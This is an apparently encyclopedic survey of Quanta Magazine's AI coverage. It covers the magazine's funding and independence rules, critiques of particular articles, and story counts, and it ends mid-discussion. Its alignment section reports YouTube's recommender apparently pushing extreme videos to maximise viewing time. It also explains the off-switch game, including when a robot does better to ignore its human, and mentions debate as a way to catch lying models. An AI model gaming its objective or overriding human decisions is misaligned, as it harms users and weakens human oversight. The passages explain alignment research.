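# Quanta Magazine's Coverage of Artificial Intelligence

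## Quanta's founding, funding and editorial rules

Quanta Magazine is a free online magazine about basic research, which is done to understand something rather than to develop a product. The Simons Foundation, a private philanthropy in New York, publishes and funds it. Quanta's writers cover mathematics, physics, biology and computer science for readers with no training in those fields, and they now regularly cover artificial intelligence (AI).

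Most of what people now call AI is machine learning, which involves building programs that improve at a task by adjusting themselves to data instead of following hand-written rules. A neural network is a machine-learning program made of many simple connected units, and training sets the strength of each connection. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

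### How the magazine began

In 2012 Thomas Lin was a digital editor at The New York Times, where he had worked on the national desk and then the science desk. Someone from the Simons Foundation asked him whether he knew any good science editors. Lin asked about the job so that he could recommend someone, and made it clear that he had no interest in public relations work himself. When he learned that the foundation already had one publication with editorial independence, he began to wonder whether he could start a magazine with the same independence. Lin told this story in a radio interview with the investor Barry Ritholtz, which Ritholtz (2019) published as *Transcript*.

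Ritholtz's *Spreading the Word About Science and Math* (2019), a column that accompanied the interview, gives a slightly different account, in which the foundation wanted an editor for an existing magazine and Lin came back with another idea. In both accounts, Lin proposed *Quanta*.

It opened that year as Simons Science News. In May 2013 one of its contributors, Erica Klarreich, told Lin that a little-known lecturer had solved a major problem about the gaps between prime numbers. In his farewell letter of April 2024, *My Fantastic Voyage at Quanta Magazine*, Lin recalls working through the weekend with her because the Times might have the story on Monday. They published on Sunday evening, and by the next morning the traffic had crashed the site. That summer Lin renamed the magazine Quanta, after Einstein's description of photons as "quanta of light".

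The money came from James Simons, a mathematician and former code breaker who headed the mathematics department at Stony Brook University and later founded the hedge fund Renaissance Technologies. He and his wife, Marilyn Simons, set up the foundation. She was its president when Lin spoke to Ritholtz in 2019, and she led its education and outreach work, which included Quanta. The foundation supports universities, individual researchers and large collaborations in mathematics and the physical and life sciences, according to the Science Philanthropy Alliance's *Simons Foundation* profile. It also runs the Flatiron Institute, a research centre whose scientists use computation to study physics, biology and astronomy. In its latest annual report, the Simons Foundation (2026) notes that many of the projects it features depend on AI methods.

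Because the foundation covers the costs, Quanta needs neither subscribers nor advertisers. It also lets other outlets reprint its articles for free. The Simons Foundation's *New Quanta Magazine Website Launched* (2017) named Wired and The Atlantic among these partners and reported more than 3 million visitors the previous year. Lin told Ritholtz that the figure for 2018 was over 7 million. The magazine won a National Magazine Award for general excellence in 2020. In 2022, it won a Pulitzer Prize for explanatory reporting with a package on the James Webb Space Telescope by Natalie Wolchover and her colleagues.

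Lin left the magazine in April 2024, about sixteen months after the release of ChatGPT. Samir Patel, previously editor-in-chief of Atlas Obscura and before that deputy editor of Archaeology, took over on April 15. Lin stayed at the Simons Foundation to run a new imprint, Quanta Books, the foundation said when it announced Patel's appointment. The imprint's first title, *The Proof in the Code*, is about Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

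### The mission, and where AI fits

On its About page, Quanta Magazine states its purpose as improving public understanding of science and lists its fields as mathematics, theoretical physics, theoretical computer science and the basic life sciences. Theoretical computer science is the mathematical study of what computers can do and how much time and memory they need to do it. The editors write that they leave health, medicine, technology, engineering and the environment to traditional news organizations, which they say already report on them excellently. Lin told Ritholtz that before starting the magazine he had looked at mainstream science coverage, found mostly health and technology, and thought it "a little disheartening".

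AI falls on both sides of this line. A mathematician who studies why a trained neural network works on examples that were not in its training data is doing basic research, while a company that sells access to the same network is in the technology business. If the editors applied the mission statement strictly, they would report on how language models work and leave product launches, share prices and lawsuits to others. The statement, which does not contain the words "artificial intelligence," offers little guidance on cases in between, such as a scientific result that a company announces about its own product.

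Computer science may have been a later addition to Quanta's subjects. The library catalogue WorldCat describes the magazine as covering only mathematics and the physical and life sciences, but by 2017 the foundation was also listing computer science. Quanta then covered AI mainly under computer science, and the computer science desk conceived the April 2025 series on AI and science, according to the magazine's announcement at its release.

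The editors have since written AI into the magazine's purpose more directly. In Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* (2026), which they updated on March 3, they say their mission includes understanding AI, covering advances in the field and explaining its "origins and impact". "Impact" covers stories about how AI affects the working lives of scientists and mathematicians, which a strict reading of the four fields might have excluded.

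### The independence rules

The About page also sets out rules for the magazine's independence from the foundation. Under the first, Quanta's staff, who report to the editor-in-chief, make all editorial decisions, including which research and researchers to cover.

Nobody outside the news team reviews an article before publication. Read literally, this rule bars the scientists in a story, as well as the foundation's officers, from reviewing it.

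Quanta's staff take no part in the foundation's grant-giving or research. Researchers it funds get no preferential treatment, and the staff decide whether to cover them "solely on editorial grounds". The page also says that the articles do not represent the foundation's views.

Some of these promises are easier to check than others. If a foundation officer demanded to read a draft, someone in the newsroom would know and might object. Preferential treatment is harder to detect, because an editor can favour a familiar name without noticing, and readers cannot tell from the finished article why the editor chose the story. A ban on covering grantees would be clearer but hardly workable, because the foundation supports so much mathematics and basic science.

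None of the rules requires a writer to tell readers when the foundation has paid for the research in an article. The footer on Quanta's homepage describes the magazine as "an editorially independent publication supported by the Simons Foundation" (Quanta Magazine, 2024), but it doesn't identify who funds the scientists in each article.

Quanta's independence allows for contact between its editor and its funder. Lin told Ritholtz that he spoke with both James and Marilyn Simons, somewhat more with her, and said the foundation gave him the freedom to do "real independent journalism". This is the most detailed first-hand account of the arrangement, though Lin was the foundation's employee when he gave it.

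### From pitch to publication

Some Quanta stories start as pitches from freelancers. The biology writer Veronique Greenwood describes one in *Isotopes, Archaea, and Cold-Water Physics* (2025), an Open Notebook article on selling obscure science stories. She pitched a theory that larger and more complex life-forms had an advantage in cold, "thick" water because they could move and gather nutrients more easily. Her Quanta editor replied that it was an interesting notion they hadn't thought of before, which is the reaction she hopes for.

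Quanta looks for stories that are important as well as new. Lin told Ritholtz that experienced science journalists develop a taste for what is important, but that they are not experts and cannot rely on it. So the staff call many researchers in a field, beyond those with "their own pet theories", until they can tell whether excitement about an idea is widespread. They also learn about the caveats from these calls. Lin said Quanta never chose a story for traffic, although he did want the audience to grow.

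The calls matter more because Quanta often reports on preprints, papers that researchers post online before a journal has reviewed them. Much AI research first appears this way. Because no journal referees have checked a preprint, a Quanta writer has to find outside experts who will say whether it is sound.

Most stories take at least a few weeks. Lin estimated that a feature of a couple of thousand words took about three weeks. He said some pieces took months because the research was still unfinished, and he considered a turnaround of a few days uncommon. Editing, copy-editing and fact-checking follow the reporting. The About page lists these steps but does not explain them, so readers cannot tell from it who checks an article or how disputed facts are settled.

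Under its 2026 AI policy, Quanta does not publish stories drafted or edited with AI. Contributors must tell their editors about any use of generative AI, and staff must treat its output as "unvetted source material". The policy allows other uses, such as translation, if a person oversees them and the magazine labels any substantial use.

### A test case: the Cranmer interview

On February 28, 2025, Quanta Magazine published *The Physicist Working to Build Science-Literate AI*, an interview with Miles Cranmer, a University of Cambridge researcher who trained in astrophysics. The interview is a good test of the editorial rules because Cranmer's project had the same backer as the magazine.

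Cranmer describes two ways of attacking the "out-of-distribution" problem, the tendency of trained machine-learning models to do badly on data unlike anything in their training. One is his own software, PySR, which searches for equations that fit a data set and so turns a neural network's hidden calculations into formulas that a physicist can read. Such formulas tend to hold up better on new data, but finding them takes a great deal of computing. The other is to train one large model on as much scientific data as possible, so that fewer situations are new to it. Cranmer and more than two dozen other scientists launched Polymathic AI in 2023 to pursue this second approach. They want to build "foundation models" for science, which are large, broadly trained models that researchers can adapt to many tasks, including those for which they have only a few measurements.

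The Simons Foundation supports Polymathic AI. It announced the project in *Scientists Begin Building AI for Scientific Discovery Using Tech Behind ChatGPT* (2023), and the project's leader, Shirley Ho, ran a group at the Flatiron Institute. In the University of Cambridge's version of the announcement, Cranmer said that working with the foundation had given the team "unique resources" for research that needs more computing power than academics can usually get. The project's *Our Mission* page lists David Spergel, the foundation's president, among its scientific advisers. In a later article for the foundation, *Building an AI That Understands the Universe*, Tompa (2026) quotes team member François Lanusse as saying that conventional funding agencies would not have made the work possible.

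The interview's introduction and questions and answers discuss Polymathic AI at some length but never name the Simons Foundation or the Flatiron Institute. Unless a separate editor's note accompanied the piece, readers had only the general footer, which would not have disclosed that Quanta's funder was also backing the project.

Quanta's published rules do not require this disclosure, and the omission is weak evidence of favouritism. Polymathic AI had members at several major universities and had released two large public data sets, so an editor with no tie to the foundation could easily have wanted the story. The interviewer also asks hard questions about what is missing from AI for science, whether the new models will make up false answers, and whether they will automate scientists' work. Cranmer concedes that pretraining on scientific data reduces false answers but does not eliminate them.

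The format is a bigger worry. Lin says that in a reported article, the writer checks a claim with other experts and prints their doubts. Cranmer is the only scientist who speaks in this interview, so nobody else assesses his plan. Disclosing the funding would have taken only a sentence, and it would have helped readers most in this kind of piece. One interview can't show whether grantees get better coverage in Quanta than other researchers, which would require comparing many articles.

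### Criticism of the funding tie

The most pointed published criticism concerns physics. On February 1, 2024, the magazine ran *In a ‘Dark Dimension,’ Physicists Search for the Universe’s Missing Matter*, about a proposal, derived from string theory, that dark matter lies in a relatively large extra dimension. Peter Woit, a Columbia University mathematician and longtime critic of string theory, attacked the article in a blog post, *This Week’s Hype* (Woit, 2024). In the comments, he pointed out that the foundation had given one of its two targeted grants for 2023 in mathematics and physical sciences to the physicist Cumrun Vafa for work on the same topic. Woit argued that Quanta's editors judge research "through a very similar lens" to the one the foundation uses for its grants, and so arrive at the same people, but he did not accuse the foundation of ordering the story.

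Woit softened this later in the discussion. He wrote that in most fields the magazine and the foundation were arguably choosing better than other organizations. He thought fundamental physics was the exception because both listen to researchers at elite institutions, and he believed the leading people in that field were overselling their results. He also acknowledged that Quanta's writer had consulted outside experts, two of whom doubted the idea in print. Another commenter, Peter Shor, noted that the magazine sometimes covers rivals to string theory, though he wanted more such coverage.

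In another post titled *This Week's Hype*, Woit relayed a complaint from the physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, a former regular columnist for Quanta. She said the magazine stopped publishing her after a column in which she argued that physicists were misleading the public about black holes. Woit took this as a sign that science outlets prefer good news. The story is second-hand and gives only her side. It concerns editorial taste, with no suggestion that the foundation was involved.

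Quanta seems not to have answered Woit directly. Its standing reply is the rules on its About page, which keep the foundation's officers out of the newsroom and the newsroom out of grant decisions. The rules can't prevent what Woit complains about, which is the two groups consulting the same experts and coming away with the same idea of what is promising.

The Simons Foundation, which funds Quanta, now also funds a collaboration on how large neural networks learn, compute and reason, led by Surya Ganguli of Stanford University. Quanta's writers cover the same questions in their AI reporting, and some of the experts they call will be people the foundation already pays.

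## Machine learning in the computer science section before ChatGPT

### How computer science became a section

The website of the BRAIN Initiative, a US neuroscience programme, omits computer science from its description of Quanta, as WorldCat does, which suggests that the magazine added the subject later. The oldest entry on the magazine's archive page *What's up in Computer Science* is from December 2012, and the next is from January 2015. Editors can add old stories to a new section, so the 2012 entry is weak evidence of an earlier start. Quanta published nine computer science stories between January and October 2015 and kept to roughly that rate for the next two years, so 2015 is the most likely starting date for a regular section.

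The computer science section published nine stories in 2015 and another nine between late September and mid-December 2021. Only one of the 2015 stories, an interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, was clearly about AI, while five of the later nine dealt with AI or neural networks.

Quanta ran a combined annual review, "The Year in Math and Computer Science," in December of 2018, 2019 and 2021. Computer science had its own review by December 2023, so the split came in 2022 or 2023.

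Quanta reported on machine learning before it had a regular section for the subject. Its *What's up in Machine learning* begins in July 2013 and has five stories from 2013 and 2014, including one on flu viruses and one on the genome.

### What the stories were about

The first of those five, *As Machines Get Smarter, Evidence They Learn Like Us* (2013), is mostly about the brain. It explains the Boltzmann machine, a neural network that Geoffrey Hinton and Terry Sejnowski invented in 1983. The program measures how often two connected artificial neurons fire together, both when it is receiving data and when the input is off. It strengthens the connection if they fire together more often with data and weakens it if they do so less often. Hinton and his colleagues had proposed that the brain uses sleep to take the measurement without input. The psychologist Sue Becker called the model "the best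 possibility we really have for understanding the brain at present". The neuroscientist Bruno Olshausen was more cautious and estimated that researchers understood only 15 percent of the activity in the visual cortex.

Comparisons with brains remained common for the next nine years. *Mapping the Brain to Build Better Machines* (April 2016) followed a project to work out the brain's learning rules and use them in machine learning. *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (September 2021) covered neuroscientists who had trained an artificial network to imitate one biological neuron. *How Transformers Seem to Mimic Parts of the Brain* came out in September 2022, eleven weeks before ChatGPT. It was about how well transformers, the type of neural network that ChatGPT uses, model the brain's sense of place.

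Many other stories were about why neural networks work or fail. *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think* (January 2019) is an interview with Been Kim, who was building what she called a "translator for humans". Her field is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network and why it produces its outputs. *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures* (July 2019) explained that image-recognition programs often fail because they rely more on texture than on outline. *Machines Beat Humans on a Reading Test. But Do They Understand?* (October 2019) was about BERT, a language program that outscored people on reading tests but, in Quanta Magazine's summary, also "revealed how far AI has to go".

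Doubts about whether machines understand anything came up often, especially in interviews. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), Judea Pearl argued that AI was stuck and needed to learn to ask why things happen. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute made a related case in *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (July 2021). She said a network that has seen millions of pictures of bridges can recognize a new one but cannot extend the concept to bridging the gender gap. Some researchers expected systems like GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, to learn that kind of abstraction if they had enough data, but Mitchell did not.

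Quanta was less sceptical when scientists used machine learning as a tool. Its writers reported on programs that could predict the behaviour of chaotic systems (April 2018), forecast earthquakes in the laboratory (September 2019) and find hidden structure in glass (July 2020). In these stories the scientists can check the program's answer against an experiment or a known result, so whether it "understands" matters less. The last such story before ChatGPT's release, *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication*, appeared a week earlier, on November 23, 2022, and covered mathematicians who had built on the results of a game-playing network.

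Some stories, such as those on the Go-playing program AlphaGo or on new computer chips, fit none of these groups. Language models got little attention. Quanta published 17 stories under its "Artificial intelligence" tag between mid-February and late November 2022. Judging by the headlines and summaries, only *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (April 2022) was mainly about language programs. *Will Transformers Take Over Artificial Intelligence?* (March 2022) began with language but focused on the spread of transformers into image recognition.

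### The 2017 article on the information bottleneck

*New Theory Cracks Open the Black Box of Deep Learning* (2017) was the magazine's most ambitious early attempt to explain why neural networks work. Deep learning is machine learning with neural networks that have many layers. The article came out on September 21 as one of three stories in the series "Wired to Learn", and Wired reprinted it. It covered a theory from Naftali Tishby, a computer scientist and neuroscientist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. In August, AI researchers had widely shared a video of a Berlin conference talk where he presented new evidence for the theory.

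The idea goes back to a 1999 paper in which Tishby, Fernando Pereira and William Bialek worked out how to define the relevant part of a signal. Let X be the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and let Y be the answer, such as the word "dog". Let T be some summary of X. A good summary keeps as little of X as possible while still predicting Y. They measured both with mutual information, written I(A;B), which is the number of bits that knowing A tells you about B. The best summary is the one that minimizes

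I(X;T) − β I(T;Y)

where β sets how much a bit about the answer is worth compared with a bit about the input. If a photograph has a house behind the dog, describing the house makes T longer and does not help to predict "dog", so the best summary leaves it out. This is the "information bottleneck". In *Deep Learning and the Information Bottleneck Principle* (2015), Tishby and Noga Zaslavsky applied it to deep learning, with each layer of the network as a T.

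The evidence that Quanta reported in 2017 came from experiments by Tishby and his student Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. They trained small networks of 282 connections each to label inputs as 1 or 0, and tracked how much information each layer held about the input and the label. Training seemed to have two phases. In a short "fitting" phase, the layers learned to predict the labels, while their information about the input stayed level or rose a little. In a much longer "compression" phase, the layers lost information about the input, and the networks got better at generalizing, or labelling examples they had not seen before.

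Tishby said that forgetting is "the most important part of learning." He and Shwartz-Ziv attributed the compression to stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which adjusts a network's connections after each small, random sample of the training data. Accidental patterns push a connection up in one sample and down in the next. The pair argued that these random changes erase details such as the house, while the real link between pixels and "dog" survives.

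The article's claims are more cautious than its headline. Quanta's writer limited the results to "the cases they studied" and said it remained to be seen whether networks could generalize without compression. Hinton had emailed Tishby that the idea "may be the answer to a really major puzzle", but also said he would have to hear the talk another 10,000 times to understand it. Brenden Lake, who studies how people and machines learn, pointed out that children can learn a new written character from one example, with no long compression phase.

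The most important doubt came from Andrew Saxe, then at Harvard, who said that some very large networks seemed to generalize well without a drawn-out compression phase. Tishby replied that Saxe's networks were not standard, and that he and Shwartz-Ziv had since seen both phases in a network with 330,000 connections that recognized handwritten digits. "I'm completely convinced now that this is a general phenomenon," he said. The pair's preliminary paper did not include these experiments, so readers could not weigh Tishby's answer against Saxe's objection.

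### What happened when Saxe tested the theory

Saxe's group had a paper, *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, ready within about two months. A blog post with the same title discussed the still-anonymous submission on November 24, 2017, and called it "an important update". The final version, by Saxe, Dapello, Kolchinsky and colleagues (2018), tested three claims: that training has a fitting phase followed by a compression phase, that compression causes good generalization, and that the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes compression. They concluded that none of these claims holds in general.

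Saxe and colleagues first ran Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv's code and got the same two phases. Then they changed the activation function, the rule that turns the total input to an artificial neuron into its output. The original networks used tanh, which squeezes every output into the range from −1 to 1 and flattens out at both ends. They replaced it with ReLU, a more common choice in practice, which turns negative totals into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression phase disappeared. Information about the input rose throughout training in every ReLU layer, yet the network still generalized well.

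They traced the difference to the way both groups measured information. In a network with continuous outputs and no added noise, the mutual information between the input and a layer is generally infinite. To get a finite number, Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv had sorted each neuron's output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1. Early in training, the outputs spread across more bins as the weights grow from small values. Later, the weights are so large that nearly every output lands in one of the two end bins. An output spread evenly over 30 bins would carry almost 5 bits, while one always in one of two bins carries at most 1. The measured information therefore falls, even though the network never uses the bins.

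Saxe and colleagues also found evidence against the other two claims. When they trained a tanh network on 30 percent of the data, it compressed but still overfitted, meaning that it did noticeably worse on new examples than on its training data. Some simpler networks generalized well without compressing. When they removed the randomness from training by using the whole data set for every adjustment, the tanh networks still compressed.

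Saxe and colleagues' results supported part of Tishby's intuition. When they gave a network 30 useful inputs and 70 useless ones, it lost information about the useless ones. But it did so while learning from the useful ones rather than in a separate phase, and its total information about the input still increased. They also said that the bottleneck principle is broader than the claims they had tested and might yet be useful.

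Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv replied that their critics had estimated the mutual information incorrectly. The reply had some merit, because both groups relied on approximations. Later researchers tried better ones. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell, 2019) found compression even with activation functions that do not flatten out, which counts against part of Saxe's explanation. But the amount varied a lot between networks with different starting weights, and only compression in the last layer was associated with better generalization. *Information Bottleneck* (2021) used networks with limited numerical precision, for which the information could be calculated exactly. It found compression in the output layer and, with tanh, in the last hidden layer, but none in the hidden layers of ReLU networks.

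Given these results, the 2017 theory describes only some layers in some networks. The review *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) concludes that any link between compression and generalization "is not a simple causal relation". *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2025) accepts that the compression in tanh networks was not a genuine effect, and proposes a new version of the theory based on synergy, the extra predictive power that inputs have in combination.

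Quanta seems not to have reported any of this. Its article had no correction or later note as of July 2026. Two later stories about theories of deep learning, from January 2019 and October 2021, do not mention the bottleneck in their headlines or summaries, though a writer may have mentioned it in passing somewhere. Quanta's editors sometimes update old entries. After the mathematician Vladimir Voevodsky died, they added the news to the summary of a 2015 story about him. A similar line on the 2017 article would have told readers that the doubt Saxe raised in it had become a serious challenge to the theory.

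### Alignment before ChatGPT

Quanta's coverage of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what people intend, began with *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015), an interview with Russell, a professor at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook. He imagined a household robot that finds no food in the fridge and cooks the cat because nobody told it what a cat means to a family. He wanted machines to work out human values by watching what people do. He admitted there might be no way to prove that a program able to rewrite itself would keep its original goals.

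Natalie Wolchover returned to Russell's research on January 30, 2020, in *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*. She could now cite the example of YouTube, which billions of people used. YouTube had set its recommendation program to maximize viewing time, and users and computer scientists had noticed that the program seemed to do so by suggesting more and more extreme videos. Russell argued that such failures are inevitable when engineers give a machine a fixed goal, because nobody can list every exception and trade-off in advance. He thought a machine should instead aim to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about them, and learn them from human behaviour.

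Wolchover uses the "off-switch game", a mathematical model from Russell's group, to explain why the uncertainty matters. A robot, Robbie, can book an expensive hotel room for a woman, Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. Robbie can also ask Harriet first and let her cancel. If every value in the range is equally likely, there is a 60 percent chance that she wants the room, in which case it is worth 30 on average. Otherwise she says no and the result is 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, compared with 10 for booking without asking. Russell and his collaborators proved that a robot like Robbie will generally prefer to let the human decide unless it is certain what she would do.

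The calculation depends on Harriet knowing what she wants. If she gave the wrong answer at random more than about 31 percent of the time, Robbie would do better to ignore her and book the room. Russell raises a version of this problem in the article, saying that human behaviour is so far from rational that it might be very hard for a machine to work out the preferences behind it. He also worries that preferences change, and that it might be easier for a machine to change them, as YouTube's program arguably did, than to satisfy them.

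Wolchover adds an objection that was not on Russell's list, that some people have bad preferences and a robot that serves its owner faithfully would serve a criminal just as well. Russell answered that programmers could probably give harmful preferences less weight, though he said this was a gut feeling. The other researchers she quotes either worked on similar methods or thought the approach promising, and none argued that it was wrong. Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, credited Russell's team with making the problem much clearer, and Yoshua Bengio said that deep learning could put the idea into practice after more research.

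## Volume, writers and explanation after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2024

### How many stories

The number of stories Quanta published about AI hardly changed after OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Quanta's *Artificial intelligence* page, which collects the stories its editors give that label, lists 24 items for 2022, of which 23 came out before ChatGPT. It lists 23 for 2023 and 27 for 2024.

| Year | Period counted | AI-tagged items | Average per month |
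|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Whole year | 14 | 1.2 |
| 2021 | April to December | 12 | 1.3 |
| 2022 | Whole year | 24 | 2.0 |
| 2023 | Whole year | 23 | 1.9 |
| 2024 | Whole year | 27 | 2.3 |
| 2025 | January 1 to October 3 | 30 | 3.3 |
| 2026 | March 4 to November 4 | 18 | 2.3 |

The clearest increase came between 2021 and 2022, much of it in a single quarter. Quanta Magazine put the label on ten stories in the first three months of 2022. It used the label 14 times in the other nine months, up from 12 in the same months of 2021. Since then the rate has stayed near two a month, except in 2025, when a special series in April supplied nine of the 30 items. Without the series, the 2025 average is also 2.3 a month.

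Even the small rise in 2024 is doubtful. Five of that year's items are podcast episodes and four are year-end reviews. The summary of one review, *The Year in Physics*, mentions supersolids, superconductors and the cosmos but not AI. Without podcasts and year-end reviews, the count falls from 22 in both 2022 and 2023 to 18 in 2024.

The AI label is a rough measure in other ways. In April 2025 Quanta attached it to a story about how intelligence evolved in birds and mammals. A January 2024 article on the safety of self-driving vehicles appears on the magazine's *Machine learning* page but lacks the label. The December 2022 alignment column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* probably belongs in the count, which would bring that year to 25. A difference of two or three stories between years therefore means little, but the count did not double after ChatGPT, and a change that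 large would have been visible despite these errors.

Judging by headlines and summaries, none of the 50 items from 2023 and 2024 is mainly about a chatbot launch. The magazine's mission helps to explain this, because it leaves technology news to other outlets. The closest thing to product news is a May 2024 report on AlphaFold3, a Google DeepMind program that predicts how proteins, DNA and other molecules fit together.

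### What the language-model stories asked

The subject of the stories changed more than their number. Quanta had paid little attention to language models before ChatGPT. From May 2023 to November 2024, it published ten stories under its *Large language models* tag. It also published others without the tag, such as a May 2024 article on using game theory to make language models more consistent. Many of the ten are about whether a chatbot understands, knows or reasons about anything.

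*Chatbots Don't Know What Stuff Isn't* (May 2023) is about negation. The sentences "a robin is a bird" and "a robin is not a bird" share nearly all their words, so a program that relies on which words tend to occur together can easily treat them alike. According to the article's summary, this is "unlikely to change anytime soon". Two and a half years later, Quanta Magazine published *In a First, AI Models Analyze Language As Well As a Human* (2025), about models with "metalinguistic" abilities, meaning that they can analyse language as well as use it. Analysing language is a different skill from handling negation, so the later article doesn't refute the forecast, but few readers of the earlier one would have expected it.

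In January 2024 Quanta ran a more favourable story, *New Theory Suggests Chatbots Can Understand Text*, by Anil Ananthaswamy. It starts with Geoffrey Hinton's remark that some people believe chatbots understand what they say while others think they are "just stochastic parrots". The phrase, from a 2021 paper co-authored by the linguist Emily Bender, describes a program that strings words together by probability without understanding their meaning.

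The theory, by Sanjeev Arora of Princeton University and Anirudh Goyal of Google DeepMind, is a mathematical argument against the parrot view. It treats each piece of text as requiring several skills, such as recognizing irony. As a model grows and predicts text better, it must also get better at passages that need several skills at once. There are soon so many combinations of skills that most cannot have appeared in the training data, so a model that handles them must be doing more than repeating that data.

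Whether this amounts to understanding depends on the definition. People who define understanding as the ability to combine skills in new ways will find the argument persuasive, but those who think words get their meaning from the things they refer to will not, because the theory deals only with text.

By November 2024, Quanta Magazine was covering the question of how to tell whether a model is lying. *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth* describes a method in which two models argue for different answers and a judge, who may know less than either, picks the winner. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than the truth when an able opponent is trying to expose it. The method requires models that can argue competently, and that are therefore far more capable than chatbots that misunderstand the word "not".

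The stories did not move steadily from doubt to trust, however. In January 2025 Ananthaswamy reported, in *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, that language models struggle with tasks made up of several dependent steps and may face a hard limit. In July 2026 Quanta Magazine was still asking *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*

Lin, the founding editor, named no AI story in his farewell letter of April 2024, although the magazine had by then published dozens. He picked out stories on prime numbers, a jewel-like object in particle physics, the Fields medalists and the James Webb Space Telescope, along with an interactive map of mathematics and a video on the Riemann hypothesis. The letter is weak evidence about the newsroom's priorities, because Lin was mostly remembering projects he had worked on himself and apologized in advance for omissions.

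### Who writes the stories

Freelance contributors wrote much of Quanta's best-known AI coverage in these years. The magazine's newsletter of December 27, 2023, *Quanta's Most Popular Computer Science Stories of 2023*, begins with two AI stories by the contributors Stephen Ornes and Ananthaswamy. The third story, by staff writer Ben Brubaker, covers the history of complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Of the four staff writers named in Lin's letter, Brubaker is the only one whose beat is computer science, and he has to cover algorithms, cryptography and quantum computing as well as AI.

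Brubaker trained as a physicist, and his AI stories are often about what theorists can prove or measure. *How Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Helps Neural Networks Compute* (March 2024) explains why a language model does better when it writes out its steps. A transformer does a limited amount of computation before producing each word, and writing intermediate results lets it do more. In a newsletter that month, *Why AI Systems Still Confound Researchers*, Brubaker (2024) called it an "open secret" that even the people who build language models don't fully understand them. He likes to begin with history. *AI Challenges Our Best Laws of Language* (Brubaker, 2025) starts with a 1948 proposal by the mathematician Claude Shannon to write sentences by picking random words from books, then moves to modern linguistics.

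Ananthaswamy, who wrote *Why Machines Learn*, a book on the mathematics of machine learning, covers the more mathematical subjects. His story on the 2023 list is about computing with enormous vectors, or lists of numbers, that represent concepts. John Pavlus has written about machine understanding the longest. He wrote the 2019 article on BERT and interviewed Melanie Mitchell in 2021. In April 2024 he interviewed Ellie Pavlick, a Brown University computer scientist who makes philosophical ideas such as "meaning" testable. Ornes wrote about transformers twice in 2022, before most readers had used one.

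Two writers with other specialities wrote much of the earlier AI coverage. Natalie Wolchover, mainly a physics writer, wrote the 2017 article on the information bottleneck and the 2020 article on Stuart Russell. By 2026 she was a columnist for the magazine. Kevin Hartnett, who covered mathematics, interviewed Judea Pearl in 2018 and later wrote *The Proof in the Code* for Quanta Books.

It is harder to find out who edits them. Lin's letter identifies John Rennie and Michael Moyer as deputy editors. Moyer had developed the map of mathematics with Hartnett, which suggests that he worked on the magazine's mathematics coverage, but the letter doesn't assign AI to either man. The two Ornes articles discussed next don't name an editor.

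### Two articles on emergent abilities

On March 16, 2023, Ornes reported that language models develop some skills suddenly once they pass a certain size. Eleven months later, he reported an argument that the suddenness comes from how researchers score the tests. The two articles show how a Quanta writer builds an explanation and how it can go wrong.

Quanta Magazine's *The Unpredictable Abilities Emerging From Large AI Models* (2023) opens with a puzzle from a test of 204 tasks, which asks what film a row of emojis describes. The simplest models answered with nonsense about "a man who is a man who is a man". Medium-sized ones guessed *The Emoji Movie*, and the most complex model correctly answered *Finding Nemo*. Readers can see that something changed with size, even if they have never heard of a parameter. Ornes waits until after this example to explain that a language model works by predicting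 what comes next.

He introduces the technical terms gradually. He briefly defines "emergent", then returns to it with examples from nature such as flocks of starlings. Next he describes recurrent networks, an older design that reads a sentence word by word, and transformers, which process all the words at once. He then turns to parameters, because transformers made it practical to have many more of them. He names the test, BIG-bench, about halfway through, when the reader has a reason to want the name. After that, he complicates the account with "chain-of-thought" prompting, which asks a model to explain its reasoning and can change the model size at which a skill appears.

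The order works well, but one explanation does not. Ornes writes that parameters "can be thought of as connections between words". Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network, mostly the strengths of connections between artificial neurons, and no parameter belongs to a particular pair of words. He uses a similar comparison in the second article, where he also says that GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, has 350 billion parameters. He attaches "reportedly" to his figure for GPT-4 but not to this one, although OpenAI had published neither.

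One example in the first article needed more scepticism. An engineer had prompted ChatGPT to act as a Linux terminal and run code for the first ten prime numbers, and ChatGPT finished faster than a real machine. Those ten numbers appear in many texts, so the model may have recalled them instead of computing them.

Ornes cites five researchers. Ethan Dyer, Rishi Bommasani and Yi Tay had all helped to collect or analyse the examples of emergence, and Deep Ganguli studied harmful behaviour in large models at the AI company Anthropic. Pavlick comes closest to being an outside critic. She says large models may learn something fundamentally new, or may just learn statistical shortcuts that small ones can't, and that nobody can tell which without knowing how the models work inside. None of the five suggests that the jumps might come from the measurements.

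Yet the article already contained evidence for that. Ornes mentions that when Dyer's team turned the emoji puzzle, the article's opening example, into a multiple-choice question, the improvement became more gradual, so the jump depended on the format of the test. He also reports that only about 5 percent of the tasks, or roughly ten of the 204, showed a sharp jump, though he had earlier written of "hundreds" of emergent abilities.

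Most readers probably remembered the jumps in ability that the article described. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) linked to it on his blog the next day and called it a "nice write-up" of the fact that models gain abilities at certain "breakthrough" sizes.

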